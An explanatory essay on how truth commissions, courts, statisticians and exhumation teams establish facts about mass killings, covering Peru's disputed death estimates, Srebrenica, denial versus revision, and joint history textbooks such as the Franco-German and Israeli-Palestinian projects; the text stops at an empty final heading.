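Writers can check a complaint against the evidence only if someone has gathered evidence that both sides can inspect. For mass killings, courts, exhumation teams, statisticians and truth commissions gather most of it. A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates and reports on past abuses, usually without the power to punish anyone.

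One official ruling doesn't settle what happened. Ahmed Timol, a South African anti-apartheid activist, fell to his death from a Johannesburg police building in October 1971. The police said he had jumped, and an inquest in 1972 accepted their account. In 2017 a judge reopened the case, heard forensic experts, former detainees and the surviving policeman who said he had been in the room, and ruled that the police had murdered Timol. A writer in 1975 could honestly have reported that an inquest had found suicide, but not that Timol had killed himself, because the magistrate had relied on the word of the men who held him. A writer today can state as fact that the police murdered him, because different kinds of evidence agree, the police account was questioned in open court, and anyone can read the judge's reasons.

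### Four notions of truth

Ahmed Timol's brother Haroon testified in April 1996 before South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired. Haroon asked that future generations never forget those who had died under apartheid, and suggested naming a school after Ahmed. Because hearings like this one produced much more than facts about incidents, the commission's *TRC Final Report* distinguishes four notions of truth.

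Factual or forensic truth is accurate information obtained through impartial procedures and corroborated by other evidence. The law required the commissioners to establish it at two levels. For single incidents, they had to find out what happened to whom, where, when and how, and who was involved. For the whole period, they had to identify patterns and causes by drawing inferences from a database, as a social scientist would. A writer can state forensic truth flatly, as in "security police tortured detainees". Adding "systematically" claims a pattern, which requires many cases as evidence.

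Personal or narrative truth is a witness's own account of what they lived through. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, people told these stories in their own languages, and not as arguments in a court of law. A writer can report that a woman told the commission that soldiers burned her house, and can describe in her words what the loss meant. Her testimony alone is not enough for the writer to state as fact that soldiers burned the house. Attributing the claim to her does not imply disbelief, and the writer can drop the attribution once other evidence confirms her account.

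The report explains social truth using a distinction from the judge Albie Sachs. "Microscope truth" can be documented and proved, while "dialogue truth" is the truth of experience that people reach through discussion and debate. The commission therefore opened its hearings to the public and invited churches, political parties and the army to take part. Writers who listen in this way can explain how each community understands a war and what its fighters thought they were doing, but they can't claim agreement where there is none or treat the midpoint between two accounts as the truth.

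Healing or restorative truth concerns what the facts mean for relations among citizens and between citizens and the state. It depends on acknowledgement, which means publicly recording what the people affected often already knew. A writer can contribute by naming victims and saying plainly that they were wronged. The aim of healing doesn't justify softening the facts or, for an outsider, recommending forgiveness. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission called "to forgive is to forget" a simplistic platitude.

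The Truth and Reconciliation Commission did not always keep the four kinds of truth apart. In a minority position, commissioner Wynand Malan objected that it explained the distinction well but then accepted everything as evidence when it made findings, and placed extracts of testimony in passages about what had happened. A language model can easily make the same mistake in a summary by dropping "she testified that" from a sentence, which presents a personal truth as a forensic one without new evidence.

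### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

Testimony and graves rarely account for everyone who died. After most wars, several organisations hold lists of victims, each incomplete and each collected for its own purpose. Statisticians can estimate how many victims are on no list by looking at how far the lists overlap. Biologists developed the method to count animals, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turned up in the next, so its usual name is capture-recapture. With two lists, the formula is:

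N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of names on the two lists, m is the number of names on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a church lists 400 victims and a human rights group lists 300, with 60 names on both. The church's list includes 60 of the group's 300 victims, or 20 percent. If it includes the same share of all victims, its 400 names are 20 percent of the total, so N = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. The two lists together name 640 different people, so the estimate implies that 1,360 of the dead are on neither list.

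The estimate assumes that both lists cover the same war, region and years. It also assumes that clerks match the names correctly. If they miss 20 of the 60 matches because of variant spellings, the estimate rises to 3,000. The lists must also be independent. If the human rights group got some of its names from the church, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

The fourth assumption is that every victim was equally likely to get onto a given list, which is almost never true in war. Suppose 2,000 people died, half in a town and half in remote villages, and each list recorded half of the town's dead but only a tenth of the villages'. Each list would have 600 names, with 260 on both, and the formula would give about 1,385 deaths, far too few. Estimating the town and the villages separately, which statisticians call stratification, gives the correct figure of 1,000 for each. But if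 a group is small, the lists may share too few names from it to make an estimate possible.

In practice, researchers use more lists and more flexible models. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) mentions several uses of these estimates, including as evidence at the trials of the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević and the Guatemalan dictator Efraín Ríos Montt. The paper also warns that every such estimate projects from recorded victims to unrecorded ones, so it is only as reliable as the model used.

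### The dispute over Peru's dead

Peru's truth commission investigated the conflict of 1980 to 2000 between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The Comisión de la Verdad y Reconciliación's *Informe Final* gives 69,280 as the most probable number of deaths, with a 95 percent interval from 61,007 to 77,552. The six lists used for this estimate documented 21,951 different victims, so more than two-thirds of the total was inferred. The commission held the Shining Path responsible for 54 percent of the deaths reported to it, while its statisticians attributed 46 percent of the estimated total to the movement. Both percentages are correct, but a writer who cites either one should say which total it refers to.

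The statisticians struggled to estimate how many people the Shining Path had killed, because hardly anyone except the commission had listed its victims. One human rights organisation had recorded 2,933 deaths at the hands of the state and 78 at the hands of the guerrillas. So for each of 59 regions, the statisticians estimated the total deaths the two sides had caused, then subtracted their estimate of those the state had caused.

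In 2019 Silvio Rendon argued that this subtraction had distorted the result. He estimated deaths directly for the nine regions with enough data and extrapolated to the rest. His total was about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for most of them and the Shining Path for 18,341.

Two of the original statisticians, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied the same year. Ball (2019), in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*, summarises their three objections: Rendon's estimate was lower than the number of killings already documented, his nine regions did not represent the country, and his method did worse in a statistical comparison. The first objection rests on a government survey, published in 2006, that recorded many more of the Shining Path's victims. *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), by Ball's research group HRDAG, counts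 19,636 documented killings by the movement, after assigning a probable perpetrator to records that lacked one. Of these, 10,634 are in the 2003 lists, 13,342 are in the later survey, and 4,340 are in both, so the two-list formula gives a total of about 32,700. HRDAG says the formula is unsuitable here because the lists were not independent, but offers the result as a sign of the likely scale.

Rendon answered that a critic should compare the data with his whole range of uncertainty, not with a single number. He also showed that in 26 regions the subtraction method predicted a negative number of victims for at least one combination of lists. That criticism is strong, and Ball had already agreed that the 2003 estimates could be improved. Rendon's defence of his own figure is much weaker, because even the top of his range, 21,045, allows for only about 1,400 unrecorded Shining Path victims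 in a war fought largely in poor highland villages.

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont then used seven lists and 34,962 documented victims to estimate the Shining Path's killings directly instead of by subtraction. They recommend a total of 58,234 and give 65,958 under looser assumptions. They find that the Shining Path killed more people than the state, with near certainty in the first case and about 90 percent probability in the second. Das, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) estimated a total of 68,874 in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*. Their estimate was higher for the state than for the Shining Path, and highest for unidentified perpetrators. However, they used only the older lists, so their work is better evidence about the total than about who did the killing.

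A fair sentence for a school lesson would be "Researchers have documented nearly 35,000 people killed or disappeared, and most estimates of the total lie between 58,000 and 69,000." A longer text should add that in the fullest data more deaths are attributed to the Shining Path than to the state, and that Rendon disagrees.

### Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces under Ratko Mladić captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the United Nations had declared a safe area. Over the following days they killed about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys. The killings left more evidence, and more kinds of it, than most atrocities do.

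Some of the evidence came from the perpetrators. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in a Bosnian Serb unit, confessed in 1996 to taking part in the shooting of hundreds of prisoners at a farm. Aerial photographs showed freshly disturbed earth where investigators later found graves. In autumn 1995, Bosnian Serb forces dug up many of the graves with heavy machinery and moved the bodies to hidden sites, which broke skeletons apart and scattered them.

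The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) used DNA to reassemble the skeletons, comparing bone samples with samples from relatives. It reports a match only when it is at least 99.95 percent certain. ICMP's *Srebrenica Figures as of 30 June 2026* (2026) lists 17,726 match reports for 6,938 people. The other 10,788 reports are for additional remains of people it had already identified. Investigators have identified 7,023 of the roughly 8,000 missing people, including those identified by other methods and laboratories. The remains came from 95 mass graves and 349 surface sites.

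Scattering the remains to hide the crime created evidence of it, because finding parts of one man in two graves shows that someone moved him from one to the other. ICMP's *Thirty-One Years After the Srebrenica Genocide* (2026) describes how such links connected hidden graves to the places of execution. DNA also allows victims to be counted without relying on lists of missing people. Detektor's *More than 6767 Srebrenica Residents Identified* (2013) reports that the ICMP scientist Thomas Parsons testified at Mladić's trial that laboratories had found 7,001 distinct DNA profiles in the mass graves.

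Some of the bodies exhumed after the Srebrenica massacre had blindfolds and bound hands, which doesn't fit the claim, often made by people who deny the massacre, that the dead were soldiers who fell in battle. The judges at the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, considered this possibility and accepted that some of the bodies could be those of men killed in combat. But after another exhumation, a forensic coordinator told Detektor (2021) that men had been shot in the back of the head, which doesn't fit a battle either.

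The UN set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in The Hague in 1993. The tribunal convicted Krstić in 2001, and its appeals judges confirmed in 2004 that the killings were genocide. By ICMP's count, the tribunal tried 20 people for crimes related to Srebrenica and convicted 16 of them. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, also ruled that genocide had taken place. It held that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish the genocide but had not committed it.

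A writer can therefore call Srebrenica a genocide without attribution, but "Serbia committed genocide at Srebrenica" contradicts the court's finding. A writer who is rightly confident about the event may still be wrong about a related claim, so each claim needs its own check.

### What the findings changed

The Yugoslavia tribunal said on its website that its judgments had made it impossible for anyone to dispute the reality of what happened at Srebrenica and elsewhere. Milanović (2016), in *The Impact of the ICTY on the Former Yugoslavia*, tested that claim against opinion surveys. For most of the surveys, a polling company interviewed more than a thousand people face to face. The last survey in Bosnia was in 2012. Barely a fifth of Bosnian Serbs believed that any crime had happened at Srebrenica, and two-fifths said they had never heard of any crime there.

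Opinions of the tribunal differed by ethnic group. In Republika Srpska, the mostly Serb part of Bosnia, 84 percent of respondents viewed it negatively, compared with 39 percent in the Bosniak and Croat part. Among Serbs in Serbia, 74 percent thought Serbs had suffered the most casualties in the Yugoslav wars. Serbs and Croats who distrusted the tribunal mainly said it was biased against their own people. In *Convincing the people of international criminal courts*, Brodersen (2019) reports a similar explanation from recent scholarship, which is that people unconsciously reason about the tribunal in the way that best protects their identity.

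These surveys can't show what people would have believed without the tribunal, and some respondents who said they had never heard of the crime may not have wanted to discuss it. They are still good evidence that proof in court does not produce belief by itself. Public disbelief is no reason to present the massacre as disputed. Due weight means giving a view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, and an opinion poll is not a source about what happened in 1995. The surveys do affect how to explain the evidence, because a reader who distrusts The Hague will not learn much from "the tribunal ruled" but might follow an account of how one man's bones ended up in two graves.

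South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission quotes the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff, whose claim was more modest than the tribunal's. He wrote that all a truth commission can do is "reduce the number of lies that can be circulated unchallenged". His example was Argentina, where nobody could any longer claim that the military had not thrown half-dead victims into the sea from helicopters. In the commissioners' view, it was also no longer possible to say that only a few "bad apples" had committed gross abuses in South Africa, or that reports of abuses in the African National Congress's camps were state disinformation.

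The Bosnian surveys don't contradict Ignatieff's claim if the important word is "unchallenged". People can still lie about Srebrenica, but anyone who wants to answer them has the evidence. However, there may be nobody willing to answer in the places where people repeat a lie most often. Findings also need defending long after a commission ends. The Centro Bartolomé de las Casas (2023), a Peruvian research centre, condemned a campaign by political groups and national elites to distort and minimise what Peru's commission had documented about the armed forces. When a chatbot repeats a user's false premise in a speech or a lesson, the lie goes unchallenged there too.

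### Telling denial from revision

The Peruvian centre called that campaign "revisionism", a word that also covers ordinary historical work. For example, the memorial at Auschwitz gave a Soviet figure of four million victims for decades, until research on transport records led the museum's historians to revise it to about 1.1 million. Denial means rejecting a well-established atrocity by ignoring or distorting evidence, so the test for it must be how someone treats the evidence, however unwelcome their conclusion.

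The best-known example of this test is an English libel case. The British author David Irving sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for calling him a Holocaust denier. English law required the defendants to prove that her claims were substantially true. The historian Richard Evans and his assistants spent about two years tracing Irving's statements to his sources. In April 2000 the judge, Charles Gray, ruled for the defendants.

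Gray asked whether an objective, fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had killed Jews on a large scale, and concluded that none would. He then compared Irving's methods with those of a conscientious historian, who treats doubtful sources with caution, doesn't dismiss contrary evidence without considering it, and doesn't mistranslate documents or cut the parts that don't fit. Nearly all of Irving's mistakes favoured Hitler. Gray thought honest mistakes would not have been so one-sided, and found that Irving had deliberately distorted the evidence for ideological reasons.

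By this test, Rendon's article on Peru was revision. He published his method, used the commission's own data, and answered his critics in the same journal. He may well be wrong, but he didn't hide anything that counted against him. Someone who says that the graves at Srebrenica contain only soldiers, and never mentions the blindfolds, fails the test. A language model should discuss arguments like Rendon's on their merits. It should explain claims like the one about Srebrenica and say why they are false, without presenting them as one of two sides. Several countries also punish denial by law, but that doesn't show that a claim is false.

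Gray's test works best on an author with a long record of footnotes. It can't distinguish a denier from a pupil who has heard a rumour when a user asks about Srebrenica for the first time. A model shouldn't infer motives from a single question, and in either case it can correct the claim and show the evidence.

### Victors' justice and limited mandates

After the Second World War, eleven judges from Allied countries tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo. The court convicted all 25 defendants who remained at the end and sentenced seven to death. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, would have acquitted all 25, and his dissent became a famous objection to war crimes trials. He held that waging aggressive war had not been a crime under international law when the defendants waged it, and that the victors could not make it one afterwards. He also pointed out that the court judged only one side.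 Nobody stood trial for the atomic bombs, and several of the Allies still ruled colonies they had taken by force.

Much of this is persuasive. The Americans also shielded Emperor Hirohito from prosecution and gave immunity, in exchange for data, to Japanese scientists who had experimented on prisoners. Japanese nationalists honour Pal for his dissent, and a monument to him stands at the Yasukuni Shrine in Tokyo. But Pal accepted that Japanese troops had committed atrocities against civilians and prisoners, including at Nanjing, and called the evidence overwhelming. He disputed the charges, the choice of defendants and the proof that these particular men were responsible. A writer who cites Pal as evidence that the Nanjing massacre did not happen misrepresents him.

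Unfair selection of cases doesn't make a well-supported finding false, but it limits what a writer can infer from the findings as a whole. Most of the people the Yugoslav tribunal charged were Serbs, and many Serbs see this as proof of bias. The number of defendants from each nation depends on prosecutors' choices and the available evidence as well as on who committed crimes, so a writer should not use it to rank nations by guilt.

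Including people from both sides can make a commission's findings harder to dismiss. In Chile, President Patricio Aylwin appointed eight people to investigate abuses under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. Four of them had supported Pinochet, according to Fijalkowski's *Truth and Reconciliation Commissions*. When such a group finds that the regime killed and disappeared its opponents, a reader can't easily blame the finding on Pinochet's enemies.

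Every inquiry also has a mandate that limits what it investigates. Chile's first truth commission covered people who had died or disappeared, and torture survivors had to wait more than a decade for a second commission. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission covered killing, abduction, torture and severe ill-treatment. The forced removals, pass laws and inferior schooling that shaped millions of lives fell largely outside its individual findings. The commission acknowledged this "limited focus" and described gross inequality as apartheid's visible legacy. A model that learned about apartheid only from the commission's list of victims would describe it as a series of police abuses and leave out most of the system.

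Courts are even more limited, because they decide only whether one person is guilty of particular charges. An acquittal may mean only that prosecutors could not connect a general to a massacre that certainly took place. Milošević died before his trial ended, so the court never ruled on his guilt. The lack of a finding by a court or commission is weak evidence that nothing happened, and a writer should first check whether it was asked to investigate.

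Gready's *Truth as genre* describes truth commissions as an imperfect hybrid of state inquiry, human rights report and official history. These parts deserve different degrees of trust. A finding about who died in one village on one day rests on evidence that the commission gathered, while a chapter on why the nation fell into violence is interpretation, even if it has the same official status.

### A scale of confidence

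The scale below grades individual claims rather than whole events, because claims about the same event usually differ in grade. The claim that Ukrainian insurgents massacred Polish villagers in Volhynia belongs near the top. No international court has tried the case, but exhumations and documents support the claim, and historians agree on it. Claims about the number of dead belong lower on the scale.

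The grade depends on how many independent sources support a claim, not on how often people repeat it. This matters especially for a language model, because a popular claim appears thousands of times in its training text. Five hundred websites that copy one ministry's figure count as one source. New evidence can also raise or lower a claim's grade, as it did in Timol's case, so the wording should include a date when an inquiry is still under way.

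| Grade | What supports the claim | Example | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adjudicated and forensically confirmed | Judgments from courts that heard a defence, and physical evidence that agrees with them | The Srebrenica massacre | Flat statement: "Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys." |
| 2. Established by inquiry | A commission's corroborated findings, or agreement among historians who have examined documents, testimony and graves | Torture by South Africa's security forces | Flat statement, with the inquiry named once so that readers can check: "Torture was systematic and widespread, as the truth commission found." |
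| 3. Estimated | A published method applied to incomplete records | Deaths in Peru, 1980–2000 | A range and a documented minimum: "Most estimates run from 58,000 to 69,000. Researchers have documented nearly 35,000 victims." |
| 4. Disputed among competent researchers | Serious studies that reach different results | Whether the Shining Path or the state killed more people | The better-supported answer, then the dissent and its reason: "The fullest data point to the Shining Path. Rendon, who used a different method, disagrees." |
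| 5. Uncorroborated testimony | A witness whose account nothing else yet confirms or contradicts | A survivor's story at a hearing | Attribution to the witness: "She told the commission that soldiers burned her house." |
| 6. Single-party claim | The word of one side with an interest in the answer | An army's count of the enemies it has killed during a war | Attribution, with the lack of confirmation stated: "The army says it killed 300 fighters. Nobody independent has confirmed this." |

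## What history textbook disputes show about writing for two communities

Even when writers know how well the evidence supports each claim, they still have to arrange the claims for readers who disagree about the past. History textbook writers have worked on this problem for about a century. Their efforts are easier to study than most because governments argue over them in public and researchers can test the pupils. Some textbook writers produce a single national account, and some negotiate a joint text with colleagues from the other country in the dispute. Others print two accounts side by side, or collect conflicting sources and let pupils weigh them.

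### Japan's screened textbooks

Private publishers write Japan's school history books, and the education ministry screens each draft before schools may use it. In the decades after the Second World War, the ministry's examiners sent back some comments that authors had to follow and others that were officially only advice, though a publisher that had spent years on a book had good reason to follow the advice too.

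Ienaga Saburō, a historian who wrote a high school textbook, sued the Japanese government in 1965, 1967 and 1984, arguing that its screening of textbooks was censorship. In 1970 a Tokyo court agreed that the education ministry had censored his book, but higher courts later overturned the ruling. His last suit dealt largely with the war. Ienaga had written that the Japanese army killed great numbers of Chinese soldiers and civilians after taking Nanjing, and the examiners objected that readers might think the army had organised the killing. They also told him to delete a passage on Unit 731, which had killed prisoners in medical experiments, because they thought there was not yet enough reliable research for a textbook to discuss it. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the screening system but ruled that this deletion was unlawful, because enough research had appeared by 1983. In total, the courts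 found four of the ministry's demands in that suit unlawful and awarded Ienaga 400,000 yen.

In June 1982 Japanese newspapers reported that examiners had made a textbook author replace Japan's "aggression" in northern China with an "advance". China and South Korea protested. The story was wrong about that year's books, and one newspaper apologised, but examiners had been urging authors for years to soften the word. In November the government added a rule requiring textbooks to show international understanding when covering modern events involving Japan's Asian neighbours. "Aggression" and "advance" describe the same troop movements, but only "aggression" implies that somebody attacked. An author could apply the symmetry test by asking what to call the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria in August 1945.

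Even a single national account may not satisfy the whole nation. During the Battle of Okinawa in 1945, Japanese soldiers drove many civilians to kill themselves. In 2007, education ministry examiners had publishers remove the army from textbook sentences about these suicides, which left unclear who had driven the residents to them. Tens of thousands of Okinawans demonstrated, and the ministry then accepted wording that mentioned the army's involvement.

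### Russia's wartime schoolbook

In August 2023 the Russian education minister presented a new history textbook for the final year of school. Its main authors were Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to President Putin, and Anatoly Torkunov, the rector of a university that trains diplomats. They produced it in about five months, and schools began using it that September. It covers the years from 1945 to the present, with a chapter on the "special military operation" in Ukraine. The book describes Ukraine as an ultranationalist state and the invasion as something the West forced on Russia, and it warns pupils about faked material online. Its account follows the plot that Wertsch calls the expulsion of foreign enemies.

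Maier, in *Tools in Teaching Recent Past Conflicts*, argues that school teaching about fascism left Russians with emotionally charged myths. They could use these myths to justify fighting anyone they labelled "fascist", as Russian fighters in eastern Ukraine did.

A textbook about a current war has to rely on what the authors' own side says, because the archives are closed and nobody has tested the claims. Most of the chapter on Ukraine would get the lowest grade on the confidence scale above, but the authors present it as established fact. The new series also linked Stalin's deportation of whole peoples from the North Caucasus to collaboration with the Germans. The authors revised that passage after Chechen officials objected in September 2023 and schools in Chechnya stopped using the book. The Chechens had powerful politicians to complain for them, but no Ukrainian was in a position to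 get the chapter on Ukraine changed.

The approach has since spread. In January 2025 Medinsky presented a three-volume military history of Russia for schools, which continues up to the war in Ukraine. That September the state began introducing its single series of history books in younger classes too. Little independent evidence exists about what pupils think of these books.

### One text agreed between two countries

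In January 2003, a youth parliament in Berlin proposed a textbook with the same content for France and Germany. Étienne François describes in *Francusko-njemački udžbenik povijesti* how the two governments carried out the idea. A steering committee of almost twenty historians and education officials met about 25 times over seven years. It decided that the book would be a general history, not a history of Franco-German relations, and that the authors' own text would take up no more than a quarter of it, with sources and exercises filling the rest. The committee wrote a one-page outline for each of the eighteen chapters, and schoolteachers from the two countries then worked on the text in pairs. Grosse, who wrote one of the chapters, explains in *Njemačko-francuski udžbenik povijesti kao sinteza dvije kulture nastave* that partners read each other's drafts, which the committee and editors then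 discussed in detail, aiming for agreement on both the text and the documents.

The wars caused less trouble than outsiders expected. France and Germany fought each other three times between 1815 and 1945, yet the authors agreed on how to interpret those years. They disagreed about the period after 1945. The Germans wanted to emphasise America's generous defence of freedom, while the French wanted to mention its interests as a great power. The Germans also stressed how repressive the communist bloc was, while the French thought pupils should know that many people had once seen communism as a real alternative. The authors chose documents that brought out these differences and set questions about them, rather than looking for a wording halfway between the two views. They also added a page at the end of the chapter on how French and German perceptions differ.

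They treated some single words in the same way, and Grosse gives "nation" as an example. Germans traditionally understood it as common descent, language and culture, and the French as shared values and institutions. Each country could use its own definition to argue that Alsace belonged to it. Pupils who know this can understand the conflict without having to decide who was right.

Historians and geographers from Germany and Poland have met in a joint textbook commission since 1972, and in 1976 they published recommendations for existing schoolbooks. Porta Polonica's *The German-Polish Textbook Commission* describes the compromises they made to reach agreement. They avoided the word "expulsion" for the removal of Germans from Poland after the war, and wrote of "evacuation", "flight" and "forced relocation" instead. They left out the Hitler–Stalin pact of 1939 and the Katyń massacre, in which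 the Soviet secret police shot captured Polish officers in 1940, because mentioning either would have angered Moscow and ended the talks. Both delegations accepted the text, but it still misled pupils about how Poland had lost its independence, so agreement between two sides is weak evidence that an account is true when a third party can veto what they write.

The commission's successors produced a four-volume textbook series, *Europe – Our History*, between 2016 and 2020. *Koniec prac nad podręcznikiem polsko-niemieckim* (Dziewanowski-Stefańczyk) reports that they first compared the curricula of Poland and all sixteen German states. The textbook writers then exchanged drafts and comments in translation until each page had nearly the same content in both languages. Details that only Polish pupils needed, such as the medieval duchies, went into a Polish supplement. A section called "Points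 of View" prints contrasting opinions on one question, such as what the Battle of Warsaw in 1920 really was. *Die Rolle des Schulbuchdialogs in den Versöhnungsprozessen nach dem Zweiten Weltkrieg* (Kąkolewski, 2023) describes another pair, on responsibility for the outbreak of war in 1939. One text stresses Stalin's share, as Poles usually do, and the other mainly blames Nazi Germany.

Some difficult subjects got little coverage. The authors mostly use "forced resettlement" both for the Germans who had to leave Poland and for the Poles whom the authorities moved west from land the Soviet Union had taken. This passes the symmetry test, but Kąkolewski points out that they never explain "flight and expulsion", the phrase Germans use, or why it matters so much in German memory. They also mention only briefly the murder of Jews by their Polish neighbours at Jedwabne in 1941. He connects this brevity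 with how bitterly Poles have argued about the murders, and notes that the French and German authors wrote far more about French complicity in the Holocaust.

Negotiation between two countries also distorts how much space other countries get. François admits that the volume on 1815 to 1945 gives Britain less room than Germany, although he thinks Britain mattered more in the nineteenth century. Britain had nobody on the committee. Körber (2009), in *The Franco-German history textbook from the perspective of specialist didactics*, adds that political history dominates the series.

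### Why few schools used the joint books

By spring 2012 the French and German publishers had sold 90,000 copies of the volume on the period since 1945, but only 30,000 and 12,000 of the other two. Most schools that adopted the series as their standard textbook were bilingual or had European classes. Other teachers occasionally took documents from it. Kaufmann (2011), in *Malheureux manuel franco-allemand*, likewise contrasts enthusiastic press coverage with disappointing use in class. François explains that teachers and pupils wanted above all to prepare for final exams, which did not reward knowledge of the neighbouring country's history. A French school reform announced in 2009 made one volume partly out of date before the authors had finished it.

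According to DW's *German-Polish history textbook finally approved in Poland* (2024), Poland's national-conservative government objected that the last volume of the Polish edition had too little about the Catholic Church, had too much about the Berlin Wall at the expense of the Solidarity trade union, and was too critical of the Warsaw Uprising of 1944. The authors appealed without success to the presidents of both countries, as Notes from Poland reports, and the publisher withdrew the volume before the ministry could formally reject it. A new government approved it in July 2024.

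Approval did not bring the book into Polish classrooms. Marcin Wiatr, a co-author, estimates in an interview that Germany has taken about 40,000 copies (Pędziwol 2026, *Poles and Ukrainians to write a textbook with German support*). The publisher had earlier reported that no school in Poland had ordered the book, and Wiatr thinks this has probably not changed. Julkowska and Bömelburg, who chair the joint commission, answer in *The success of 'Europa* that sales are a very limited measure, since other German publishers are adding more Polish history to their own books. That may well be the larger effect, though they give no figures for it.

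Poland and Ukraine are now attempting a joint textbook during a war. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister decries Ukrainian school textbook that blames Poland for Volhynia massacre* (2025) reports that a Polish minister protested against the schoolbook in July 2025. She proposed that the two countries review each other's textbooks, and mentioned that a Ukrainian member of a joint commission had suggested writing one together. By April 2026 Polish, Ukrainian and German researchers were working on recommendations for such a book. They are first interviewing people, including members of the Ukrainian minority in Poland and the Polish minority in Ukraine, about what they expect from it. Wiatr hopes to publish the recommendations in Kyiv in 2028 and a first volume soon after 2030. The German-Polish commission took 48 years from its first meeting to its last volume. Wiatr expects video calls and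 generative AI to speed up the work, but Ukrainian and Polish authors will still have to agree on what to write about 1943.

### Two accounts and a blank space

Sami Adwan, a Palestinian professor of education, and Dan Bar-On, an Israeli psychologist, did not think that Israelis and Palestinians could agree on one account. In *The PRIME Shared History Project* (2006), they distinguish peacemaking, in which leaders reach a political agreement, from peace-building, which starts among ordinary people, and argue that lasting peace needs both. According to EuroClio's *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative* (2019), their institute, PRIME, brought together six Palestinian teachers, six Israeli teachers and six international observers. Each national group wrote its own account. The project's stated aim was to break down stereotypes, and it did not require a single "bridging" narrative.

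USIP's *The Dual Narrative Teaching Process* describes pages divided into three equal sections, with the Israeli account on one side, the Palestinian account on the other, and blank lines between them for pupils to write their own reactions. The war of 1948 is the War of Independence in the Israeli account and the Nakba, or catastrophe, in the Palestinian one. The Israeli chapter on the Balfour Declaration of 1917, in which Britain promised support for a Jewish national home in Palestine, opens with the rise of Zionism in nineteenth-century Europe. The Palestinian chapter opens in 1799 with a plan by Napoleon for a Jewish state, and so presents Zionism as a colonial project from the beginning.

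The teachers tried the material in their own classes while PRIME kept the project from the notice of both education authorities. Kąkolewski notes that the first Hebrew and Arabic editions appeared in 2003. Both ministries banned the book in 2010. The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics* reports that fifteen pupils at an Israeli high school near Gaza were reading it in an optional course when the Israeli ministry found out and forbade it. The ministry said that schools may only use approved books. The Palestinian ministry banned the book from two schools in the same month. Nearly all of the 2,000 printed copies went to a warehouse in Beit Jala. Eyal Naveh, one of the Israeli authors, told the newspaper that the team had not consulted either ministry and mainly wanted to show that such a book was possible.

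### Sources for the pupil to weigh

The fourth approach mostly replaces the authors' narrative with source documents. Historians from countries including Serbia, Croatia, Greece and Turkey took part in the Joint History Project, which ran in south-eastern Europe from 1999 to 2019. Kąkolewski counts four workbooks in eleven languages. They print documents from across the region, with questions, on subjects such as the Balkan Wars and the Second World War. Countries could use them without giving up their own textbooks, which avoided some of the difficulties of the joint books but also made the workbooks easy for teachers to ignore.

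The Franco-German series includes exercises of this kind. In one, pupils write as journalists close to the Social Democrats or to the conservatives, producing an obituary of Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany and banned socialist organisations. They learn how far a verdict on him depends on the writer's position, and they have to find facts to support either version.

Choosing the documents also shapes the story. If an editor prints three letters from soldiers and none from villagers, pupils see only the soldiers' side of the war and have no villager's account to compare it with. Pupils need time and background knowledge to weigh sources, because a propaganda leaflet and a court record look much alike on a worksheet until someone explains how each came about.

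### What happened to the pupils

The joint textbooks are the least studied. Grosse reports that her pupils thought the Franco-German book more "objective" than national ones and trusted it more because authors from both countries had written it. But they attended a Franco-German school and were talking to one of the book's authors.

The best experiments come from Israel. When the education researcher Tsafrir Goldberg promoted teaching from several perspectives, critics said it harmed pupils' loyalty to their nation. In *Cutting Across Time*, he explains how he turned these accusations into research questions. *Looking at their side of the conflict?* reports a quasi-experiment in which 176 Jewish and Arab participants were randomly assigned to learn from one authoritative account, read both sides' accounts with empathy, or examine conflicting sources critically. Interest in the other side's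 perspective fell among those who learned from a single account and rose among those who read both accounts with empathy. The rise was larger among Arab participants, who belong to the minority, than among Jewish participants.

The effects on perceived responsibility were less consistent. After the empathetic lessons, Jewish participants saw their own side as less responsible for the conflict, while Arab participants saw theirs as more responsible. Critical work with sources had the opposite effect on each group. A method that makes one community more self-critical may therefore make the other less so, and the difference could depend on which community holds more power.

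In a related experiment, reported in *Look, each side says something different*, 75 Jewish and 85 Arab adolescents studied the origins of the Palestinian refugee problem in one of three ways, or joined a control group, and then discussed it together. Jewish pupils dominated the discussion less after reading two narratives or working critically with sources. Pupils who had learned the official account agreed on solutions less often than the others.

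Since the early 1990s, Catholic and Protestant schools in Northern Ireland have followed a common curriculum that teaches pupils to examine evidence and compare interpretations. Keith Barton and Alan McCully interviewed 253 pupils for a study published in 2005. Many valued hearing the other side, but as they progressed through school they increasingly picked out the parts of the curriculum that supported their own community's story. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another curriculum would have done better.

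Avishag Reisman's study of 236 pupils in San Francisco, published in 2012, suggests that pupils can spend their time on sources without learning fewer facts, a common worry about this kind of teaching. After six months of lessons built around documents, they did better than pupils in ordinary classes on both factual knowledge and historical reasoning. But the subject was American history, and most pupils had no relatives who had died on one side of the events they studied, so the results may not apply to pupils who do.

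The evidence is limited in several ways. In the study with 176 participants, each combination of community and method had only about thirty people if the groups were equal. Both Israeli experiments measured results soon after a short course, so it is unknown whether the change lasted for years or survived the next outbreak of fighting. All of these pupils also had a teacher or researcher in the room.

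### Do parallel accounts harden division?

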